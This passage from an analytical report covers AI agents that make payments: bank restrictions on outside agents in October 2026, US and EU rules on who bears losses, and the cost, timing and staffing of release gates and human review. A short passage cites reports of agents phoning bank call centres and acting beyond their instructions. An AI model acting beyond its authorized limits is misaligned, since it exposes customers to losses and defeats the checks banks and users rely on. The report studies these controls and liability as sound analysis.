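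Luitel's other objection still holds, because AP2 does not specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep mandates or how to retrieve them in a dispute. Congress may not settle these questions soon. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records but, as Luitel points out, would not expressly require records that connect the customer's instruction to the merchant's sale and the payment.

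### Agents that use the customer's password

Many agents log in to the bank as the customer, using a username and password that the customer has typed into the agent. The agent can then do anything the customer can, including adding payees and changing the contact address. If the customer has told the agent to spend no more than $300, the bank doesn't receive that instruction.

National Law Review (2026) explains that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems cannot distinguish it from the customer and keep no separate record of what it did. The customer can cancel the agent's access only by changing the password. If thieves break into the agent provider's systems, they may get the passwords of all its users.

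Banks already have a safer way to share information. In open banking, an approved company such as Plaid connects to the bank with the customer's permission and can read balances and transactions. Under the American banks' current arrangements, agents cannot move money through these connections.

### The restrictions of October 2026

Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse in early autumn 2026, and banks worried that customers would give it their passwords. Within a few weeks, several banks announced or confirmed limits on outside agents.

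| Institution | Position | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase (13 October) | Bars outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials | Share read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab (16 October) | Blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | Use planned connections that read data but cannot move money |
| Citigroup (16 October) | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions on its digital platforms | Share limited read-only data through approved providers |
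| Morgan Stanley (reported 22 October) | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | |
| Bank of America (reported in October) | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out rules on liability | |
| Wells Fargo (terms effective 24 November) | Puts the risk of using an agent on the customer | Use an agent, unless the bank limits or ends its access |

Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer. The bank also disclaims any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan tries to block such agents, but from January 2027 its terms will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, so the customer may still have to pay if an agent gets through.

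Few incidents are known. Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks an agent trying to move clients' money. Axios reported that some agents had phoned banks' call centres or seemed to act beyond their instructions. Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The security case therefore rests mainly on what a password allows an agent to do, which is a good enough reason to refuse password logins.

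Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, has said that his bank is working with AI providers to make sure a person authorizes money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank had joined ASB Bank, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest in publishing principles for agent payments on 22 September. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the principles call for safe transactions and for customers and merchants to be able to choose how they pay and get paid. The six banks warned that some providers might steer purchases towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also complained that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved.

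### The banks' interest in deposits

Banks also have money at stake. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%, so a household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year when it could earn $330 to $500. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could do it every night. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

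Banks are meanwhile building their own tools. JPMorgan is working on a service called Smart Cash sweep and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, industry commentator Crone urges banks to bring language models into their own services before outside models take their customers.

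Even a bank with no deposits to lose would have good security reasons to refuse shared passwords. The motive to keep deposits matters more when judging what banks offer instead. A connection that let an agent pay only named payees, up to a fixed limit, would remove most of the danger of sharing a password, but it would also make deposits easier to move. If banks still limit agents to read-only access after such connections have proved safe, commercial interest will be the likelier explanation.

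Regulation could require banks to give customers' agents access to account data. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered banks to share account data, free of charge, with companies their customers authorize. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Whether banks may charge fees, and who counts as a customer's representative, are still undecided.

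### Settled American rules on who pays

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It generally treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone else started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card, password or other means of access, the person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

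The official commentary applies the exception even when the person goes beyond what the customer permitted, as when a relative borrows a card for groceries and buys a television. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the legal position between customers and their banks largely settled. A customer who shares a password and later cancels the agent's permission should therefore tell the bank as well as the provider.

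A consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer is usually limited to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days, and to $500 after that. The loss can be higher if the consumer leaves unauthorized transfers on a statement unreported for more than 60 days. A bank cannot take these rights away by contract. Terms like Wells Fargo's can therefore repeat the rule on shared passwords, but they cannot make a customer liable beyond these limits for transfers made by a thief's agent.

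Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. A cardholder can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the cost.

Businesses have much less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its business customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company whose agent sends $48,200 with a valid treasury login should not expect the bank to refund the money.

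### What lawyers expect

Several legal questions are unsettled, and law firms' views on them are predictions. A credit card purchase is authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this rule arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had not yet applied ordinary agency law to autonomous AI systems.

It is also unclear whether signing a mandate with a $300 limit counts as handing over a means of access under Regulation E. A customer could argue that the mandate, unlike a password, gave access to only $300 rather than the whole account.

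Goodwin sees the greatest uncertainty in disputes between customers and the providers of their agents. It expects courts to decide them case by case, looking at what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Many disputes will concern conditions that nobody wrote down. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement, including the price limit, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer may still say that nobody would have authorized such a ticket.

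### European law

Under the national laws that implement the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies having consented, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment. The bank's record that someone used the card or login does not necessarily prove consent.

The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Customers must take reasonable steps to protect their passwords. National courts must decide whether giving a password to an AI agent is gross negligence, and their answer may depend on what the bank's terms and warnings said.

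A customer can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the merchant started the payment, the customer's authorization did not state the exact amount, and the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. This rule suits agents' purchases well. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive, but the existing rules still applied in October 2026.

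### A $420 ticket

The customer in the earlier example allowed an agent to buy a $300 ticket, but the agent bought one for $420. The customer wants the money back, and whether they get it depends on what an investigator finds about the agent's authority.

| Finding | US bank account or debit card, with access given to the agent | US credit card | EU account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had authority to spend $420, because the customer approved the higher price when asked | Customer pays | Customer pays | Customer pays |
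| The agent had authority to buy a ticket, but only up to $300 | Customer pays the bank's charge and can claim against the agent's provider | Customer probably pays, if a court finds apparent authority | Customer can argue that there was no consent to this amount, and the bank may answer that the customer was grossly negligent |
| The agent had no authority, because the customer had ended its permission and told the bank | Bank refunds $420 | Card issuer refunds $420 | Bank refunds the full amount |

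The first and last rows follow from settled rules. The middle row is settled only for the American bank account, and even there a dispute with the agent's provider remains. A customer who goes to the concert can probably claim only the extra $120, because they used the ticket. A customer who rejects the ticket at once can more plausibly claim the full $420, less anything the merchant refunds.

The payment method affects how easily anyone can reach these findings. If the agent used a password, the bank has a record of a normal login and payment, and only the provider's chat log records the $300 limit. With AP2, the open mandate would show a limit of $300 and the closed mandate a price of $420, so the credential provider should have refused to issue a token. If it issued one anyway, the two mandates would be strong evidence of its mistake, although the customer would still need a contract or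 a court to make it pay.

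## What the controls cost in delay and staff time

The burden of a control depends on how long the payment can wait and whether a person has to review it. A customer waiting for a concert ticket will notice a ten-second check, but a supplier who expects a batch transfer on Thursday won't. Human review matters because it costs far more per payment than a software check.

### A delay budget

A delay budget compares the time a payment can spare with the time its checks need. These are planning figures for one payment:

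| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the written rules | 0.001 s | Assumption |
| Verify the token's signature, confirm that it is unused and save the result | 0.008 s | Average in tests by Wang |
| Read the supplier file, purchase order, bank balance and sanctions list | 0.2 s | Assumption: four lookups of 0.05 s, one after another |
| Have a language model compare the documents | 3 s | Assumption |
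| Have a person review the payment | 240 s, plus any wait in the queue | Assumption |

The automatic checks in the first three rows take about 0.21 seconds. Nearly all of that time is spent reading data from other systems, so faster rules or signatures would save almost no time. If the policy engine runs the four lookups in parallel, the total falls to about 0.06 seconds.

| Payment | Time to spare | Automatic checks | With a model call | With a person |
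|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorization | 2 seconds | Fit | Too slow | Too slow |
| Instant transfer in euros, once the bank has the order | 10 seconds, shared with the payee's bank | Fit | Fit if the model answers promptly | Too slow |
| Wire | 2 hours until the bank's cut-off | Fit | Fit | Fit unless the queue is long |
| Batch transfer | 5 hours until the bank's cut-off | Fit | Fit | Fit unless the queue is long |

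The ten-second limit is the only time in this table set by law. The other times are assumptions, which a company should replace with its own bank's cut-offs and its card network's time-outs.

A large batch of payments can still miss its deadline, even when checking any one payment would leave hours to spare. Checking 20,000 payments one after another at 0.21 seconds each takes 70 minutes. Adding a three-second model call to each check raises the total to almost 18 hours, so the company would need at least four copies of the checker running in parallel to finish within five hours.

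### When the ten seconds start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payee's bank to make an instant transfer in euros available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers since October 2025. Michiel Hoogeveen, who led work on the law, contrasted instant transfers with waiting two or three working days for money, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*.

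A company's own release gate runs before the bank receives the payment order, so the time it takes doesn't count toward the ten-second limit. If a French company's agent proposes an instant transfer of €48,200 at 10:20:00 and a manager spends four minutes reviewing it, the bank receives the order at 10:24:00 and the payee must have the money by 10:24:10.

A gate inside the bank, however, uses part of the ten-second limit if it runs after the bank has received the order. The regulation requires the payer's bank to check immediately that it can process the payment, reserve or debit the money, and send the payment on. A three-second model call would leave seven seconds for everything else, including the payee's bank. A four-minute review cannot fit, so the bank's software has to accept or refuse the payment without one.

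The clock starts at a different moment in some cases:

- If the payer and the bank have agreed on a time for the transfer, the ten seconds run from that time. A company that submits an order at 14:00 for 16:00 gives the bank two hours to check it.
- If a company submits many orders as a package and the bank splits them up, the clock for each payment starts when the bank has separated it from the package. The bank must start doing so immediately and finish as soon as possible, so it cannot use this step to hold payments for review.
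- If the payer's account is not in euros, the clock starts once the bank has converted the amount, which it must do immediately.

The bank must also compare the payee's name with the account number, but it does this before the payer authorizes the transfer, so the check doesn't use the ten seconds either. Companies may opt out of this check for packages of payments. Opting out avoids interruptions when names differ slightly, but it removes a warning that might have shown that account 9023 didn't belong to the supplier.

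The regulation also lets companies set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment, which causes no delay for ordinary payments. The bank must refuse any order that exceeds the maximum. The company can change it at any time before placing an order, so the agent's login must not be able to change it.

Banks will soon have to do more within the same ten seconds. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation requires real-time monitoring of instant transfers and links refunds to failures to monitor, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that banks would have to comply from the first half of 2028.

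### What ZeroGate's fast path leaves out

A company can shorten the last step before a payment by doing some of the work earlier. Wang measured how much time this saves in ZeroGate, a general release gate for agents' actions.

On the ordinary path, a worker program picks up a request, asks an approval service to review it and sign a token, and then takes the token to the gate. On the fast path, the service reviews the request and signs the token before the worker picks up the request, so the worker skips the round trip to the service. The gate still makes the payment adapter's checks on the token's signature, contents, expiry and single use. It also confirms the agent's identity, compares the token with its local copy of the policy and system state, checks that enough budget remains, and saves a receipt before releasing anything.

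Wang timed both paths with 1, 8 and 32 workers. The middle columns show the time within which 95% of requests went from being picked up by a worker to getting the gate's permission to send. The last two columns show the average time for the whole job, from the start of preparation to a final check of the result.

| Workers | Last step, ordinary | Last step, fast | Whole job, ordinary | Whole job, fast |
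|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The fast path cut the time taken by the last step by 55% to 97%, and cut it most when 32 workers were competing for the approval service. But the whole job took longer every time. In the fast runs, the service prepared all 160 requests in a batch before the workers sent any of them, so most requests spent their time waiting. In one typical record, review took 7 milliseconds, the gate took 7, and another 1,162 were mostly spent waiting.

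The tests consisted of 4,800 small file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud, all of which succeeded. They used a single setup with no payments, human reviewers or language model, and the approval service applied fixed rules. The results therefore give a fair idea of how long a signature check and a database write take, but not of how long a bank would take to approve a payment.

Preparing early makes sense when the payment has to wait anyway. A company that approves invoices in the morning and pays them at 16:00 can finish the slow preparation by noon without delaying anyone. But a customer who asks an agent to buy a ticket now would wait for the preparation instead of the approval. If people cancel or change many of the prepared payments, the company also pays for reviews it never uses.

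### Stale checks

A payment's critical path is the set of steps that must finish before the payment can be released. Moving a check off that path saves time, but the facts may change between the check and the payment.

Wang also wrote test requests covering payments, email, software deployment and storage, of which 1,360 called for a refusal. A full set of rules refused them all. It allowed 240 without the rules on whether facts were still current, and 140 without the comparison between the approved action and the actual one. Wang chose the cases, so the numbers don't predict how often such errors occur, but they show that a fast path that skips either check can allow requests the gate should refuse.

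For prepared work, Wang proposes calculating how much time remains before it becomes unsafe to use:

time left = earlier of (token expiry, end of guaranteed freshness) − current time − safety margin

Suppose a token expires at 10:30, the supplier-data team has locked the supplier's account details until 10:25, and the company allows one minute for clock differences and remaining work. At 10:20, the company has four minutes left. Without the lock, nobody can say how long the account number will stay correct. In the $48,200 example, it changed three minutes after the approval. Wang has not tested the formula.

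For payments, the company should do the slow work early, such as matching documents, phoning the supplier and getting the manager's approval. It should leave the quick checks until just before release. These checks take a fifth of a second in the delay budget above, so running them earlier would save very little time, and they would miss any later change to the payment.

EU law has moved one check so that it no longer holds up payments. Banks used to compare the payer and payee of each transfer with the sanctions lists. This flagged very many transfers, most of them wrongly. Staff couldn't clear a flagged instant transfer in the time allowed, so banks rejected it.

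The European Union now requires each bank that offers instant transfers to check its own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any new or amended EU asset freeze takes effect. The payer's bank checks the payer and the payee's bank checks the payee, so both parties should be covered. Neither bank may repeat this check while it carries out an instant transfer. This restriction applies only to checks for EU asset freezes and EU bans on making funds available to named parties. Banks may still check individual transfers to comply with other sanctions or with money-laundering law.

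The weakness is the time between a new freeze and the next check. If a freeze takes effect at 09:00 and the bank finishes rechecking its customers at 09:40, a payment to the frozen customer at 09:20 goes through. Checking each transfer would leave the same gap if the bank had not loaded the new list. RedCompass Labs' *5 things to know about the Instant Payments Regulation Q&A update* reports that the European Commission's *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024) makes banks responsible for closing the gap without waiting for the Commission to update its own list.

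The ban covers banks and other payment firms. A company can still screen payees in its own policy engine before it sends the order.

### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a day, its rules escalate 3% of them, and a reviewer needs four minutes for each:

20,000 × 3% = 600 cases

600 × 4 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

If each reviewer has six hours a day for this work, the company needs 40 ÷ 6 = 6.7, or seven people, who would be busy almost all the time. To keep reviewers busy at most 80% of the time, it needs 40 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 8.3, or nine people.

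The spare time looks wasteful, but without it the queue grows very long. Cases don't arrive evenly. When several arrive together, they have to wait, and when none arrive, the reviewer's idle minutes are lost. For a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for the average wait is:

average wait = time per case × occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy)

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before a four-minute review |
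|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours |

Going from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the reviewer and makes the average wait almost five times as long. A team with a shared queue does better, because a case can go to whoever is free first. The equivalent formula for teams, Erlang C, gives these results for the 600 cases:

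| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Cases that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 86% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 83% | 53% | 1.6 minutes |
| 9 | 74% | 31% | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 17% | 13 seconds |

These are long-run averages for cases that arrive at a steady rate during the reviewers' six hours, with any backlog carried over to the next day. Real cases often arrive in bursts, for example just before a payment run, which makes the waits longer.

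The calculation depends heavily on the figure of four minutes per case. If 50 of the 600 cases need a 20-minute phone call to a supplier, the daily work rises from 40 hours to 53. Nine reviewers would then be busy 99% of the time, and the company would need twelve to bring that back to 80%.

When the queue gets too long, the company has to choose which cases come first. Wang points out that always taking the most urgent case can leave others waiting indefinitely, and suggests reserving some capacity for the oldest ones.

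### What is known about the cost of review

Human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the cost of running a banking agent, according to a widely repeated figure from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, uses the figure to argue that banks should match oversight to risk.

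McKinsey's claim is narrower because it concerns an agent doing a customer-service task in banking, not one that prepares payments. It covers only variable costs, which rise with each task, and leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and data scientists to maintain the agent. Language model usage charges made up another 20% to 25% of the variable costs. McKinsey bases the numbers on its own experience and gives no sample or method.

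If the figures are roughly right, cutting review time would save more than finding a cheaper model. At the middle of each range, halving review time would save about 36% of the variable cost, while halving model charges would save about 11%.

McKinsey also expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. At 10%, the company with 20,000 payments a day would have 2,000 cases a day to review and need 23 fully occupied reviewers. The number of staff therefore grows quickly if the rules escalate too many payments. The comparison doesn't show that 3% is too low for payments, because taking on a customer is a different job from paying a known supplier.

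An agent can be a good investment even when review costs are high. In McKinsey's illustration, the full cost of opening a bank account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams still providing oversight.

### When a review pays for itself

A review saves money on average if the loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong, L the loss if a wrong payment goes out, c the share of wrong payments that reviewers catch, and R the cost of a review. Then a review pays when:

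p × L × c > R

Dividing both sides by p × c gives the smallest loss that justifies a review:

L > R ÷ (p × c)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, and the company loses the whole amount of any wrong payment it releases. A review takes four minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $4. The threshold is then $4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $5,000, and the company should review payments above that amount and release smaller ones automatically.

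The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Situation | Error probability | Catch rate | Cost of review | Review payments above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.1% | 80% | $4 | $5,000 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 0.1% | 40% | $4 | $10,000 |
| The company usually recovers half the money | 0.1% | 80% | $4 | $10,000 |
| Recently changed account | 2% | 80% | $4 | $250 |
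| Recently changed account, with a 20-minute phone call | 2% | 95% | $20 | $1,053 |

A single threshold for all payments is therefore a poor rule. The $4 cost per case is also too low if the company pays reviewers for their spare time. Nine reviewers paid $60 an hour for six hours cost $3,240 a day, or $5.40 for each of the 600 cases, which raises the base threshold to $6,750.

The formula covers only accidental errors, but a thief who learns the threshold can split a payment to stay below it. So the company still needs its limits on the total paid to each payee and its random sample of smaller payments.

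The formula also treats each payment separately. If an employee enters a wrong account number for a regular supplier, 40 payments of $1,200 may go to the wrong account. Each is too small to review, but a reviewer who catches the first could prevent a loss of $48,000. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the catch rate falls, which raises the threshold for review.

Delay costs money as well. A company that misses a 2% early-payment discount on $48,200 loses $964, far more than the price of the review. Reviewers also stop some good payments by mistake. With D for the average cost of delay, f for the share of good payments that reviewers wrongly refuse, and F for the cost of each such refusal, the threshold becomes approximately:

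L > (R + D + f × F) ÷ (p × c)

If delay costs $1 per review on average and reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of good payments at a cost of $25 per refusal, each review costs $1.75 more and the threshold rises from $5,000 to about $7,190.

Legal duties don't depend on the amount, so a compliance officer has to look at a possible sanctions match even on a $40 payment. A firm may also want to review large payments that pass the formula, because an average doesn't measure whether the firm could survive the loss.

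The formula is most useful for ordinary mistakes in routine payments, where a company can estimate p from past corrections and c from planted errors. The company shouldn't use it to set the rules for fraud or sanctions.

### Four ways to reduce the work

Companies can cut review time by approving payees in advance, reviewing payments in batches, checking only a sample, or releasing payments after a delay unless someone objects.

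| Method | What it saves | What it exposes | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved payees | Repeated checks of the same supplier | Payments after the supplier's situation has changed | Approve an exact account, with a maximum amount and an end date |
| Batching | Time spent opening and closing cases | A bad payment among many good ones, and a wait for the batch to fill | Show new and changed accounts separately |
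| Sampling | Most reviews of low-value payments | Losses on payments outside the sample | Add a daily cap |
| Delayed release | Any review when nobody objects | Payments that go out because nobody read the alert | Exclude new accounts and payments with an early deadline |

Pre-approval probably saves the most where the company pays the same suppliers repeatedly. Suppose 200 of the 600 daily cases are wires to regular suppliers, which the rules escalate only because wires are hard to reverse. If the company approves those accounts in advance, 400 cases remain. They take about 27 hours to review, so six reviewers instead of nine can handle them at 80% occupancy. But 200 wires a day then leave without anyone looking at them, and if a thief takes over a supplier's real account, the company will keep paying into it.

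Batching by itself saves little time if the reviewer still has to examine every payment. Sixty payments at four minutes each take four hours, whether or not they arrive together. Batching saves time when the reviewer can look up shared facts once, such as a contract that covers 15 of the invoices. Wang would let reviewers use the same evidence for several actions, but would still require a separate decision and a separate single-use token for each action.

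Sampling is the easiest control to budget for because the company chooses how many cases to review. Reviewing 1% of 18,000 low-value payments takes 12 hours of staff time a day. If the review happens before release, reviewers can stop any payment in the sample, but every sampled payment is delayed.

Delayed release uses the least staff time, but it suits only payments that can wait, such as a batch transfer that isn't due until Friday.

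### False denials, outages and rule changes

Wrongly refused payments add to the cost of reviewers' wages. If the rules wrongly refuse 0.5% of the 20,000 payments, or 100 a day, and an employee needs 15 minutes to sort out each one, the work would take 25 hours a day, more than half as much time as the review itself. That figure leaves out any losses from a supplier stopping deliveries over an unpaid invoice. In Jing's tests on a computer, the full system refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks, so a company should measure its own rate before assuming 0.5%.

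If the gate fails closed during an outage, payments wait and the reviewers may run out of cases. Suppose the policy engine stops for two of the reviewers' six working hours that day. Seven reviewers have 28 hours left for 40 hours of cases, so 12 hours of work carry over. On a normal day they have only two hours to spare, so they need six days to catch up. Nine reviewers carry over four hours and finish them the next day.

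Urgent payments during an outage need the manual route. If two people each spend ten minutes on a payment, 30 payments take ten hours of staff time. A standby policy engine may cost less than using the manual route often.

Rules and agents also need regular maintenance. McKinsey reports that companies often have to adjust working agents every couple of days as models, connected systems and business requirements change. Each adjustment to a payment agent may require new tests, a second person's approval and a replay of old payments. If this work takes six hours per adjustment and the company makes ten adjustments a month, it needs 60 hours of skilled work a month, compared with roughly 840 hours of review over 21 working days.

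A badly chosen rule can take up far more staff time than it took to write. If a new rule raises the escalation rate from 3% to 4%, reviewers get 200 more cases a day and spend another 13 hours on them. The nine people who had time to spare are then busy 99% of the time, and the queue starts to grow. When a company tests a new rule on old payments, it should count both the errors the rule would catch and the extra cases it would create.
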